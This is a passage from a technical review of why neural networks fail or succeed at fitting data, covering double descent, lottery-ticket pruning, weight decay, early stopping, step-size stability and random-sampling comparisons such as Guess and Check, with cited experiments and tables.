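Training can also fail to fit every example in networks that have far more weights than examples. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) proved this for networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function from noisy labels. With enough data, a network of any width ends up close to ordinary least squares, the best linear fit, instead of fitting the noise.

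The starting weights have to be small. The network's output is then close to zero, so its error on each example is simply the label. A hidden unit with incoming weights *w* is pulled in the direction

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the examples with w·xₖ > 0

At first the units turn much faster than they grow, and most turn until they point along their own *D(w)* or directly opposite to it.

The number of directions a unit can settle in depends on the data. If the training inputs are all perpendicular to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, there are about 2ⁿ such directions, and the units stay spread out. With many examples, *D(w)* is close to its average over all possible data, and for a linear target that average allows only two directions, so the units gather into two bundles. Units in the same bundle are active on the same examples, so their gradients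 point the same way and the bundle doesn't spread out. The network then computes only what two ReLU units could, however wide it is. Each bundle grows into the least-squares fit for its half of the inputs, and training ends there.

The theorem requires *n* to be at least of order d³ log d, where *d* is the number of inputs. It also has two artificial conditions. No input may lie near the plane where the target function is zero, and each unit's outgoing weight must start at least twice as large as its incoming weights.

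Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in their experiments. They used 8 million steps of SGD to train networks with 10,000 hidden units and 60,000 weights on data with five inputs and noise of variance 0.09. With up to about 3,000 examples, the networks fitted the training set exactly and had a much higher test loss than least squares. With more examples, they stopped fitting the noise, and their test loss fell close to 0.09, the lowest possible value. With ten inputs, the networks stopped fitting the training set exactly at around 10,000 examples, and their results came close to those of least squares only at around 80,000.

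Other researchers had argued that a large learning rate keeps gradient descent from settling at an exact fit. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion took a network that had failed to fit 8,000 examples exactly and trained it for another 4 million steps while cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815, so the network was stuck at a high loss, as in explanation (a).

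Infinitely wide networks with smooth GELU units should fit the data, since their units keep covering all directions. But GELU networks with 10,000 units could not fit 500 examples, and they failed with even fewer examples than the ReLU networks did. Training with Adam gave similar results.

This is an optimisation failure by the usual definition, since a network of that size can fit the data exactly as long as no input is a multiple of another. The failure also improves predictions. When the input dimension d is fixed, the excess error of least squares shrinks in proportion to d/n as the number of training examples n grows, while networks that fit the noise exactly keep some excess error however much data they get. Advani and Saxe had to stop training early to avoid fitting the noise, but here training stops by itself. Narrowing the network should also make little difference in this setting,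 because it behaves like two units at any width.

Boursier and Flammarion point to similar transitions in image generators and in Transformers that learn from examples in their input. They caution that nobody has shown the same mechanism causes them.

### Lottery tickets

Another way to shrink a network, besides narrowing it, is pruning, which deletes individual weights from a trained network, usually the smallest, and leaves the layers as wide as before. Researchers had known for decades that a pruned network can keep its accuracy, but that training the same sparse network from fresh weights tends to give worse results.

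Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting weights were part of the reason small networks train worse. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the surviving ones to their values before training, and trained again. They usually repeated this, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. If the smaller network trained as well as the full one, they called it a winning ticket.

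"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" trained a network with 266,000 weights to classify MNIST digits, then pruned it and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The resulting subnetwork, called a ticket, reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network when it kept 21% of the weights. The same sparse network with new random weights took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. Tickets matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained, whereas with new random weights the accuracy began to drop at 21%.

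With at least 5% of the weights, both kinds of network reached 100% training accuracy, but the tickets did better on the test set. Both kinds also had the same connections, so this is a case of explanation (c), in which training finds a poor fit although a better one exists at that size.

Frankle and Carbin also offered an explanation for why large networks train well, which they presented as an untested conjecture. A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain one with lucky starting weights, which SGD then trains. On this view, a small network does badly because it is less likely to contain such a subnetwork, not because it is too small to represent a good solution.

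### Why the tickets win

Later work weakened the claim about lucky starting weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) compared pruned networks that kept their original starting weights with the same networks given new random ones, on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. The table shows test accuracy after deleting 95% of the weights in the convolutional layers.

| Network | Learning rate | Ticket | Fresh weights |
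|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 87.76% | 87.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 88.75% | 88.59% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, which is standard for these networks, the ticket's advantage is within the variation between runs. Fresh weights trained at 0.1 also beat tickets trained at 0.01, so the higher rate helps more than the ticket does.

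For larger networks and datasets, tickets work only if the surviving weights are reset to their values from early in training, not to their random starting values. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that a ticket starts in the same valley of the loss as the pruned network it came from, and that training it leads back to nearly the same function. The ticket therefore works because it contains information from the full network's training run, which a fresh start lacks.

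They also found that sparse networks can train badly because their starting weights are on the wrong scale. The standard scale assumes that every unit has all its connections, so in a sparse network the signals shrink from layer to layer and the gradients start out tiny. In a small digit classifier with 98% of its weights deleted, correcting the scale raised test accuracy from 11%, roughly chance, to 90%. The correction made no difference to the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which rescales the signals between layers.

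More recently, researchers have studied which information the ticket carries. A network's hidden units can appear in any order, so a pattern of deleted weights from one training run may apply to the wrong units in another. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained two full networks from different starting weights, matched their hidden units by how they responded to the same images, and reordered the first network's pattern to suit the second. The reordered pattern worked better than the original on CIFAR and ImageNet, and the improvement grew as they deleted more weights. But it still did badly from fresh random weights, and needed some early training of the full network first. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reports that any random starting weights with the ticket's pattern and the signs of its surviving weights trained to about the accuracy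 of the full network.

### Sparse double descent

Pruning can also produce a double descent curve. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong, deleted 20% of the remaining weights, retrained, and repeated. At first, accuracy changed little. Then test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed high. As they deleted more, often over 90% of the weights in total, the networks lost the ability to fit the wrong labels and test accuracy rose again. With further deletion, both training and test accuracy collapsed.

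The dip also appeared when they deleted weights at random, so it does not depend on choosing the weights cleverly. Slow convergence doesn't explain the dip, because the networks at every sparsity had stopped improving. With clean labels, He and colleagues rarely saw a dip. Each network's best test accuracy during training dipped only slightly, as in the size sweeps on MNIST by Spigler and colleagues.

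With noisy labels, networks with fresh starting weights sometimes predicted better than lottery tickets. They showed the same dip and recovery, but with fewer weights deleted. At some sparsities they could no longer fit the wrong labels, while the tickets still could. As in Boursier and Flammarion's wide networks, fitting less of the data gave better predictions.

He and colleagues also restored the deleted weights, setting them to zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. The networks left their good sparse solutions and overfitted badly. The loss fell steadily along a straight line from the old solution to the new one, so the good solution was not a minimum for the full network, and training had stayed there only because the connections were missing.

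### A search problem or a size problem

If a small network does badly because training can't find its good solutions, it should be possible to find better ones by other means. In sparse networks, it is. Evci and colleagues (in their 2020 work) compared several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Network | Share of weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 76.8% |
| Lottery ticket, reset to step 5,000 | 20% | 75.8% |
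| Sparse, connections change during training | 20% | 74.4% |
| Narrower network with all its connections | about 20% | 72.0% |
| Sparse, fresh weights and fixed connections | 20% | 70.6% |

Four of the networks have about the same number of weights, but their accuracies differ by up to five points, so the number of weights alone can't explain the gaps.

An earlier experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet gives more direct evidence that training misses solutions. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) compared gradually pruning a full network with training the same pattern of connections from random weights. Training from random weights ended at a higher training loss, even though the loss fell steadily along a straight line from those weights to the pruned solution. From this worse solution, they found no path to the better one that didn't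 first raise the loss, as long as the deleted weights stayed at zero. When they let those weights vary, they consistently found paths with a much lower loss, so the extra dimensions seem to help training escape worse solutions.

They acknowledge that a more complicated path through the sparse weights might exist, and that a saddle is hard to distinguish from a minimum in such a large space. ResNet-50 doesn't normally fit all of ImageNet's training images, so the experiment concerns networks below the interpolation threshold and doesn't explain why test error rises among networks that fit their data perfectly. The MNIST tickets are closer to that case, but their advantage was about half a point.

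Unlike a narrow network, a sparse one also has connections spread over layers as wide as the original's. The positions of these connections hold information in addition to the values of their weights. Specifying which fifth of the connections to keep takes up to 3.6 bits per connection kept, and pruning chooses them after training on the same data.

Some pruning methods remove whole filters, which leaves a narrower network with all its connections. For these networks, there is little evidence of a search problem. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* compared training them from fresh weights with further training from the weights inherited from the large network. In a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the filters removed, the inherited weights reached 74.2% test accuracy. Fresh weights reached 75.1% after the same number of epochs and 75.7% after longer training. The full network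 reached 76.8%. Lottery tickets did not beat fresh weights in narrowed networks at either learning rate tested.

Inheriting weights from a large network is only one way to look for a better solution, and these networks were trained on clean labels and still fairly wide. But for narrower networks, the kind a size sweep compares, pruning has not found good solutions that ordinary training misses.

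## Experiments that change the optimiser, training time or regularisation

Liu and Flanigan tested how much training contributes to the peak by varying many parts of the training procedure while keeping the network and data fixed. They found that almost anything that slows training makes the peak smaller.

### Slow training hides the peak

Most of the experiments used random feature models, in which a fixed layer of random weights turns each image into *P* features and training adjusts only the last layer. They used 500 training images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10, with the original labels and the squared loss. The interpolation threshold is therefore at *P* = 500, and the largest models had 2,500 features.

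The standard run was 1,000 epochs of SGD with momentum, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32. It used no weight decay or early stopping, because both are known to flatten the peak. These settings were chosen so that the largest model reached zero training error within the first tenth of the run, and every model with at least 500 features reached it by the end. The experiments then changed one setting at a time.

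| Change to the standard run | Peak at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Inputs not normalised, or scaled down | None |
| Smaller random weights in the fixed layer | None |
| Lower learning rate | Smaller or none |
| Learning rate reduced at every step | None |
| Batches of 256 or 500 | None |
| Sigmoid units in place of ReLU | None |
| SAGA, a slower gradient method | Mild |
| Exact solution by matrix algebra | Error close to random guessing |

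The peak was highest where the training loss at the threshold was lowest. Larger batches are included because they give fewer steps per epoch. With 500 images, a batch size of 32 gives 16 steps and a full batch gives one.

Running the slow settings about ten times longer brought the peak back in every case. A lower learning rate with ten times the epochs gave exactly the same curves as the standard rate, as expected if progress depends only on step size times the number of steps.

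The peak forms well after training error reaches zero. In the standard run, models near the threshold reached zero training error after about 50 epochs, but there was no peak in runs of fewer than 200 epochs. The peak then grew until the end of the run, while training error stayed at zero and training loss kept falling. To see the peak in the slow settings, Liu and Flanigan usually had to train for 200 to 400 times as long as it took to reach zero training error. So two models can both classify every training image correctly while only the one with the lower training loss shows the peak.

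They explain some of these results by the condition number of the feature matrix, which was higher when they scaled the features down. But they used ReLU features without bias terms, so scaling multiplies every singular value by the same factor and can't change the condition number. A simpler explanation is that scaling the features down makes the eigenvalues smaller, which slows training in every direction at a fixed learning rate.

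### Why a better optimiser gives a worse model

The exact solver minimises the squared training loss best but produces the worst classifier. Models near the threshold already classify the training examples correctly after about 50 epochs, and reducing the loss further only brings their ten outputs closer to the targets.

The part of each target that random features can't express acts as noise. At *P* = 500, only one set of weights matches all 500 targets for a class, and it has to match the noise too. As in linear regression, that takes very large weights along the directions in which the training images hardly vary. Gradient descent fits those directions last, and a slow optimiser stops before fitting them.

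The same choices matter less far from the threshold. Once *P* was more than three times the number of images, a lower learning rate made almost no difference to test error. A model this large no longer has the weak directions, and its loss can reach zero without very large weights.

Of the four explanations for a worse small model, (d) accounts for the peak in these random feature models, because no good exact fit exists at the threshold. Slow convergence, (b), hides the peak here rather than causing it.

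Kuzborskij and colleagues attribute a peak to optimisation error, the training error left when training stops. In their regression without noise, that error causes the whole peak, whereas Liu and Flanigan see it as protection against fitting noise. Training for longer should therefore shrink a peak caused by slow convergence and raise one caused by fitting noise. Implicit bias can't explain the peak in a random feature model, because there is only one exact fit at the threshold, but it may matter in networks that learn their features.

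### How far the "if and only if" claim holds

Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent appears if and only if the optimiser finds a minimum with sufficiently low loss. Their evidence is good for random feature models on small image sets. They repeated every experiment at least five times, and longer training restored the peak for each factor they tested.

A low training loss isn't enough to produce a peak. The model must also contain some directions in which the data barely vary, and there must be something like noise to fit. In linear regression without label noise, an exact fit at the threshold recovers the true weights, so there is no peak. The discrete Fourier transform also fits noisy signals exactly without a peak. A low loss isn't always necessary either, since simulations by Kuzborskij and colleagues produced a peak from unfinished training.

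The word "sufficiently" also makes the claim hard to test. Liu and Flanigan don't fix in advance how low the loss has to be, so one could always attribute a missing peak to a loss that was still too high.

There is less evidence on neural networks. They also trained networks with one hidden layer for 1,500 epochs and report that the results match. If these networks were also trained on 500 images, the threshold of 5,000 weights corresponds to about 6 hidden units, and the largest network had about 31. With two of the four activation functions they tried, mish and softsign, the peak appeared in the random feature model but not in the network. They attribute such missing peaks to a higher training loss.

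Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer CNNs of different sizes on clean CIFAR-10 images and found a peak in test error with Adam but not with SGD. Adam's learning rate stayed constant, while SGD's started at 0.1 and fell to about 0.003 after 500,000 steps. Liu and Flanigan found that faster decay of this kind shrinks the peak. SGD may have shown no peak because it stopped at a higher loss, which a longer run could test.

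### Weight decay

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the loss, which discourages the very large weights that cause the peak. In linear regression without the penalty, fitting multiplies the noise along a direction with singular value σ by 1/σ. With the penalty, the factor is σ/(σ² + α). In the earlier example, where σ = 0.01 and noise shifted the weight by 50, a penalty with α = 0.01 reduces that shift to about 0.5. The penalty also removes about 99% of the true weight in that direction, which the data barely determine anyway.

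For some linear models, tuning the penalty removes double descent altogether. If the features are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, and we set the penalty to its best value for each model size and amount of data, then test error provably never rises as the model or the training set grows. Test error doesn't rise with more data because, with isotropic Gaussian features, the best penalty gives the same weights as Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior over the true weights, which on average can't do worse with more data.

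The table below uses the earlier example with 100 features, 40 training examples and noise variance 0.04, where features are added in random order. The penalised errors are approximate because they come from the standard formula for large samples.

| Features used | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 38 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 42 | 25 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
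| 80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The penalty removes the peak, and the largest model is still the best. It makes a very large difference near the threshold and almost none at 100 features. With the penalty, training finds good weights at 38 features, but they don't fit the training data exactly, so their existence is consistent with explanation (d).

The best penalty depends on the model's size. In this example it is about 16 times stronger at 38 features than at 100, so a single fixed weight decay may not remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues trained CNNs of many widths on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels and a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, and test error still showed double descent. Tuned weight decay also flattens the peak in neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

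Nakkiran and colleagues also kept the size of a ResNet18 fixed and varied its weight decay from 0 to 0.1, with 20% label noise. The results looked much like those from varying network size, with weaker weight decay acting like a larger network. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, show in theory and in experiments that test error can fall, rise and fall again as the strength of an L2 penalty changes. Someone who increases the penalty until test error starts to rise may therefore stop at the wrong value.

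### Stopping early

Stopping training when test error is lowest usually removes the peak too. In Nakkiran and colleagues' translation experiments, models of some sizes did worse with more training data, but more data always helped when they stopped each run at its best point. They saw no setting in which more data hurt with optimal early stopping, though they know of no reason why it couldn't.

"Deep Double Descent" reports an exception for model size. When ResNet18s were trained on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, test error peaked near the threshold even when each network was measured at the point in training where its test error was lowest. Late fitting of noise can't fully explain this, because the networks near the threshold were worse than both smaller and larger ones before that fitting did any damage. The path that training takes must also differ with width. CIFAR-100 has many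 ambiguous labels, and networks may start fitting them before they have finished learning the rest.

### What the step size rules out

In the random feature models, a smaller step size had the same effect as a shorter run. In networks that learn their features, a smaller step size can also change which solutions gradient descent is able to reach.

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature *h* along some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. If *h* is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training moves away from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 200 in any direction. A learning rate of 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000.

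Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, applied this limit to networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and noisy labels. Such a network computes a line made of straight pieces. They prove that at any minimum where gradient descent with step size η can settle, the total change in the line's slope, weighted by position, is at most 1/η − 1/2 plus a term that depends on the noise and the remaining error. The value of 1/η − 1/2 is 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 19.5 at η = 0.05. A large step size therefore forces the network to compute a simple function, much as an explicit penalty would.

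An exact fit to noisy labels is a complex function. With *n* points spread over a fixed interval, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so a line through noisy labels has slopes of order *n*. The slope changes by about that much at each of the *n* points, for a total of order n². Staying within the limit should therefore require a step size of order 1/n², which Qiao and colleagues prove for networks of any width. For 1,000 points, that means a step size of one millionth, up to a constant factor.

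With an ordinary step size and noisy data, these networks never interpolate, however wide they are. When Qiao and colleagues varied the step size of an overparameterised network, they got the classical U-shaped curve. The theorems cover full-batch gradient descent and points where the loss is smooth, and they don't guarantee that training reaches a good solution. They show that if training settles with a training loss below the noise level, the solution is close to the best possible, except near the ends of the interval.

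Boursier and Flammarion's networks still failed to fit the data exactly after the learning rate was cut to almost zero, so step size isn't the only thing that can prevent an exact fit.

### Wide networks that fit the data and still do badly

A small step size can also be harmful. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* reports a size sweep on 4,000 MNIST digits in which test error rose again in very wide networks. To find out why, the researchers retrained a network with 5,000 hidden units in several ways. The training loss was zero to three decimal places each time.

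| Learning rate | Epochs | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

The original training may have been too short, since gradient descent converges very slowly once the loss is near zero. Longer runs do improve the results slightly. But 100,000 epochs with the smaller step size gave ten times the test loss of 4,000 epochs with the larger one, even though the step size multiplied by the number of steps was two and a half times as large. So the step size itself must have changed the solution that training reached.

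The stability limit may explain this. If the poor fit has a curvature between 200 and 2,000, gradient descent can settle there at a learning rate of 0.001 but not at 0.01. Measuring the curvature at both solutions would test this explanation. Only the network trained at 0.01 learned recognisable features of the digits. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting weights, wide networks still reached zero training error, but their test errors were very large.

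This case of explanation (c) occurs in a network with about four million weights, far above the threshold. The researchers found that narrower networks gave stable results over a wide range of learning rates, so reusing a narrow network's learning rate for a wide one can make the wide network look worse than it is.

### Double descent over training time

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again within a single training run, which is called epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues described it in 2019 for ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In large networks, test error peaked around when training error approached zero, then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. In small networks, test error only fell. Epoch-wise double descent appeared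 with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule.

Nakkiran and colleagues see the peak over training time as the same phenomenon as the peak over model size, because longer training raises the effective model complexity and so takes a large network across the interpolation threshold. But in their summary of results, some networks on CIFAR-100 and all the translation models had a peak over model size with clean labels, while none of the clean-label settings they checked had one over training time.

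Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that one explanation of double descent applies to training time. According to that explanation, a model has only one way to memorise noise at the threshold and many beyond it, which accounts for peaks over model size and dataset size. For it to explain a peak over training time, gradient descent would have to memorise the noise in a harmful way and then, with more training, rearrange the weights to memorise it harmlessly. Shah couldn't rule this out but found it "rather implausible". Shah added that regularisation doesn't solve the problem, because it acts throughout training and doesn't begin at the threshold.

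Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer an account that needs no such rearrangement. They suppose that different parts of a model learn at different speeds and that each part has its own U-shaped curve. In linear regression with far more examples than features, feature *i* adds approximately

U_i(t) = vᵢbᵢ²(1 − ηvᵢ)^{2t} + (s/n)(1 − (1 − ηvᵢ)^t)²

to the test error after *t* steps, where vᵢ is the variance of the feature, bᵢ its true weight and *s* the noise variance. As in Advani and Saxe's formula, the first term is signal the model hasn't learned yet and the second is noise it has absorbed.

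In their example, one feature has variance 1 and true weight 1.5, and the other has variance 0.0225 and true weight 10. Both carry the same amount of signal, but with η = 0.05 the model learns the high-variance feature about 44 times faster. The table uses s/n = 2, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see.

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
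| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 77 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The error rises after step 16 because the model fits noise through the fast feature, and falls again because it learns signal through the slow one. The noise it has already fitted remains. If the slow feature gets a step size 44 times larger, the two features' error curves reach their lowest points at the same time, and their sum falls to 2.12, lower than at any point in the original run.

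Heckel and Yilmaz found a similar effect in real networks. In a five-layer CNN, the convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer, and in a ResNet18, the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the step sizes of individual layers removed the double descent and improved the best error reached during training. They conclude that this double descent is unrelated to overparameterisation, since it occurs in both underparameterised and overparameterised models.

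Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, analyse a linear model in which weak directions dominate late training, so test error can fall late only if those directions are informative and fairly free of noise. Noise spread evenly over all directions, as in Advani and Saxe's model, doesn't produce epochwise double descent. In ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, double descent appeared only above about 2.5% label noise and only in the wider networks. At higher noise levels, the later minimum in test error was no lower than the earlier one, so stopping early was the right choice. Filtering the slowly learned features out of the images removed double descent but made the networks worse, while changing the training dynamics removed it and kept or improved their accuracy. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, likewise uses a mathematical analysis of SGD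 to explain double descent by two time scales.

Label noise may not be the only trigger of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports on networks trained to sort simulated collider events into four classes. Test loss showed double descent over training time when the classes were as unequal as in the full simulation, but not when they were balanced. However, the unbalanced set had 7 million events and the balanced set only 800,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class balance.

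In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examine the last layer during training separately from the layers below it, which produce the representation. In the example they studied, test error rose because the representation got worse and the last layer was poorly matched to it. They attribute both problems to a non-standard training recipe.

The experiment most relevant to Shah's objection is in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026). They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network, with seven layers, learned only the correct labels. Over the next 7,000 epochs or so, it learned the wrong ones, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell until training ended at 100,000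 epochs, while the network continued to fit the wrong labels. So a network's predictions can improve while it still fits the noise it has memorised. The experiment doesn't show whether the network memorised the noise in a new way, as Shah supposed, or learned something else alongside it, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's account.

Kubo and colleagues also compared the hidden-layer signals from correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The signals separated in the later layers from about epoch 1,000, well before test loss began to fall. This separation isn't enough to produce a second descent, because the five-layer network separated the signals about as well and never showed one. The five-layer and three-layer networks trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest, and fitted both kinds of label to the same degree. Test loss in the three-layer network rose and stayed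 high. The networks differ in depth as well as in number of weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width. It does show that smaller networks can fit the same noisy data without a second descent, even with much longer training.

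## Comparing gradient descent with random sampling and averaged networks

Changing the training procedure can change which fit a network reaches, but it doesn't show how good the other fits at that size are. One way to find out is to choose all the weights at random and keep the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. The networks kept are a fair sample of the fits available at that size, and no optimiser has selected among them.

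If networks trained by gradient descent test no better than sampled or averaged networks, the architecture and the data explain the result, and implicit bias adds little. If the trained networks test better, the training method must be picking out unusually good fits. When a small trained network does badly, sampled fits that test better would establish explanation (c), that training missed a better fit. If the sampled fits do equally badly, explanation (d), that no good fit exists, becomes more likely, though a sample can miss rare good fits.

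A related method averages the predictions of many networks that fit the same data. If the average does well but the individual networks do badly, most of their errors differ from network to network.

### Guessing until the data are fitted

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tried the sampling method, which they call Guess and Check. They repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network fitted the training set. The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. Each task used two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 2 to 32 training images.

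The training sets had to be tiny because random sampling takes so many tries. Random guesses match the labels of 16 images in two classes once in 65,536 tries, and the labels of 32 images once in 4.3 billion. The odds for random networks differ, but they fall in much the same way as images are added.

A LeNet of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so very bad fits exist. Guess and Check rarely found them. At similar training loss, the networks it found had test accuracy close to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang et al. proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this, which holds that good fits take up far more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one.

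To compare networks with similar training loss, Chiang et al. first divided out the size of the weights. Otherwise, once a ReLU network classifies every example correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number pushes the loss towards zero without changing any classification. In the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better than guessing if the networks weren't sorted by loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses. They also tested gradient-free searches on more images and classes, and got accuracy similar to SGD's. They note that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such searches don't sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data.

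### How the starting weights changed the result

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and traced the similarity to the starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check stayed at about 83%, because the scale of the weights does not affect how a guessed ReLU network classifies images.

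Large starting weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies an image correctly, its loss on that image is almost zero and the gradient nearly disappears. SGD then stops soon after it fits the training images, with the decision boundary still close to them. The original comparison was therefore between random fits and SGD runs that had effectively ended early.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case and made them much like networks trained in the usual way. At least in this experiment, fits with better test accuracy occupy a small share of the volume, and SGD moves towards them even after training error reaches zero.

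### Width and depth

The same experiments can test why wide networks generalise better. Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets, and trained them on up to 32 images. They collected 100 fits with each method at each size, and repeated this for four choices of training images.

SGD's test accuracy rose with width in every setting, while the accuracy of guessed networks and the probability that a random network fitted the data hardly changed. Wider networks trained by SGD also had decision boundaries farther from the images. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD's implicit bias. Chiang et al. had reported that guessed networks also improve with width, but their comparison depended on dividing out the size of the weights in a way that treats wide and narrow networks differently. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate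 of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. The averages over all guessed networks avoid this problem because they don't use the loss.

The narrowest LeNet is a clear case of explanation (c). Trained on 400 images, it fitted them all and did well on new ones. The same weights would presumably fit most smaller sets of those digits, so a good fit exists at that width, but SGD does not find it when it has only a few images. However, the good weights came from a much larger training set, and the small one may not contain the information needed to choose them, as with the linear model that had far more features than examples. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a different optimiser could find good fits in narrow networks.

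Depth had the opposite effect. Randomly sampled networks always did worse with more layers, and deeper ones were less likely to fit the data. Networks trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Since the two methods behaved alike, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

All of these networks were well past their interpolation thresholds, since even the narrowest could fit any labelling of 32 MNIST images. The experiments therefore cover the second descent, where many settings of the weights fit the data, but not the peak. Guess and Check couldn't be used to study the peak in a size sweep like those on CIFAR-10, because random guesses would match all 50,000 labels in ten classes only once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries.

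### Counting fits for larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied somewhat larger training sets using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's states at each energy. They restricted the networks' weights to −1 or +1, so the number of possible networks is finite.

The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. It walks through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts a move with probability

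min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the move. After every step, it multiplies the estimate for its current position by a factor greater than 1. This discourages it from returning to common combinations and pushes it towards rare ones. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues. In this way it can count perfect fits that direct guessing would never find.

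Pakman and colleagues applied this to three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images. Randomly sampled perfect fits almost always had about the same test accuracy. Gradient training usually did better than these typical fits, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang et al. (2026), who estimated volumes on larger datasets with methods from molecular simulation. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang et al. found that typical networks that fit the training data did about as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better, in many models, though in one example the advantage over SGD vanished in wide enough networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead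 measures the volume around one trained network, and reports that it is smaller when the network generalises badly.

Adding data to a network of fixed size moves it towards its threshold. If SGD's advantage kept shrinking all the way there, SGD would find a fit at the threshold about as good as a typical one, and the peak would be mostly a case of (d). That is a long extrapolation, because the labels of 600 images carry about 2,000 bits of information and even the smallest of these networks has 76,000 bits of weights.

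### What theorists have proved about random fits

A simple argument shows why random fits can generalise at all. Pakman and colleagues credit it to two papers from 2024. Suppose that random weights compute the correct function with probability *p*. Guess and Check then needs at most 1/p guesses on average. A function that gets a share ε of inputs wrong passes a test on *n* random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of accepting a function at least that bad is therefore at most

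(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

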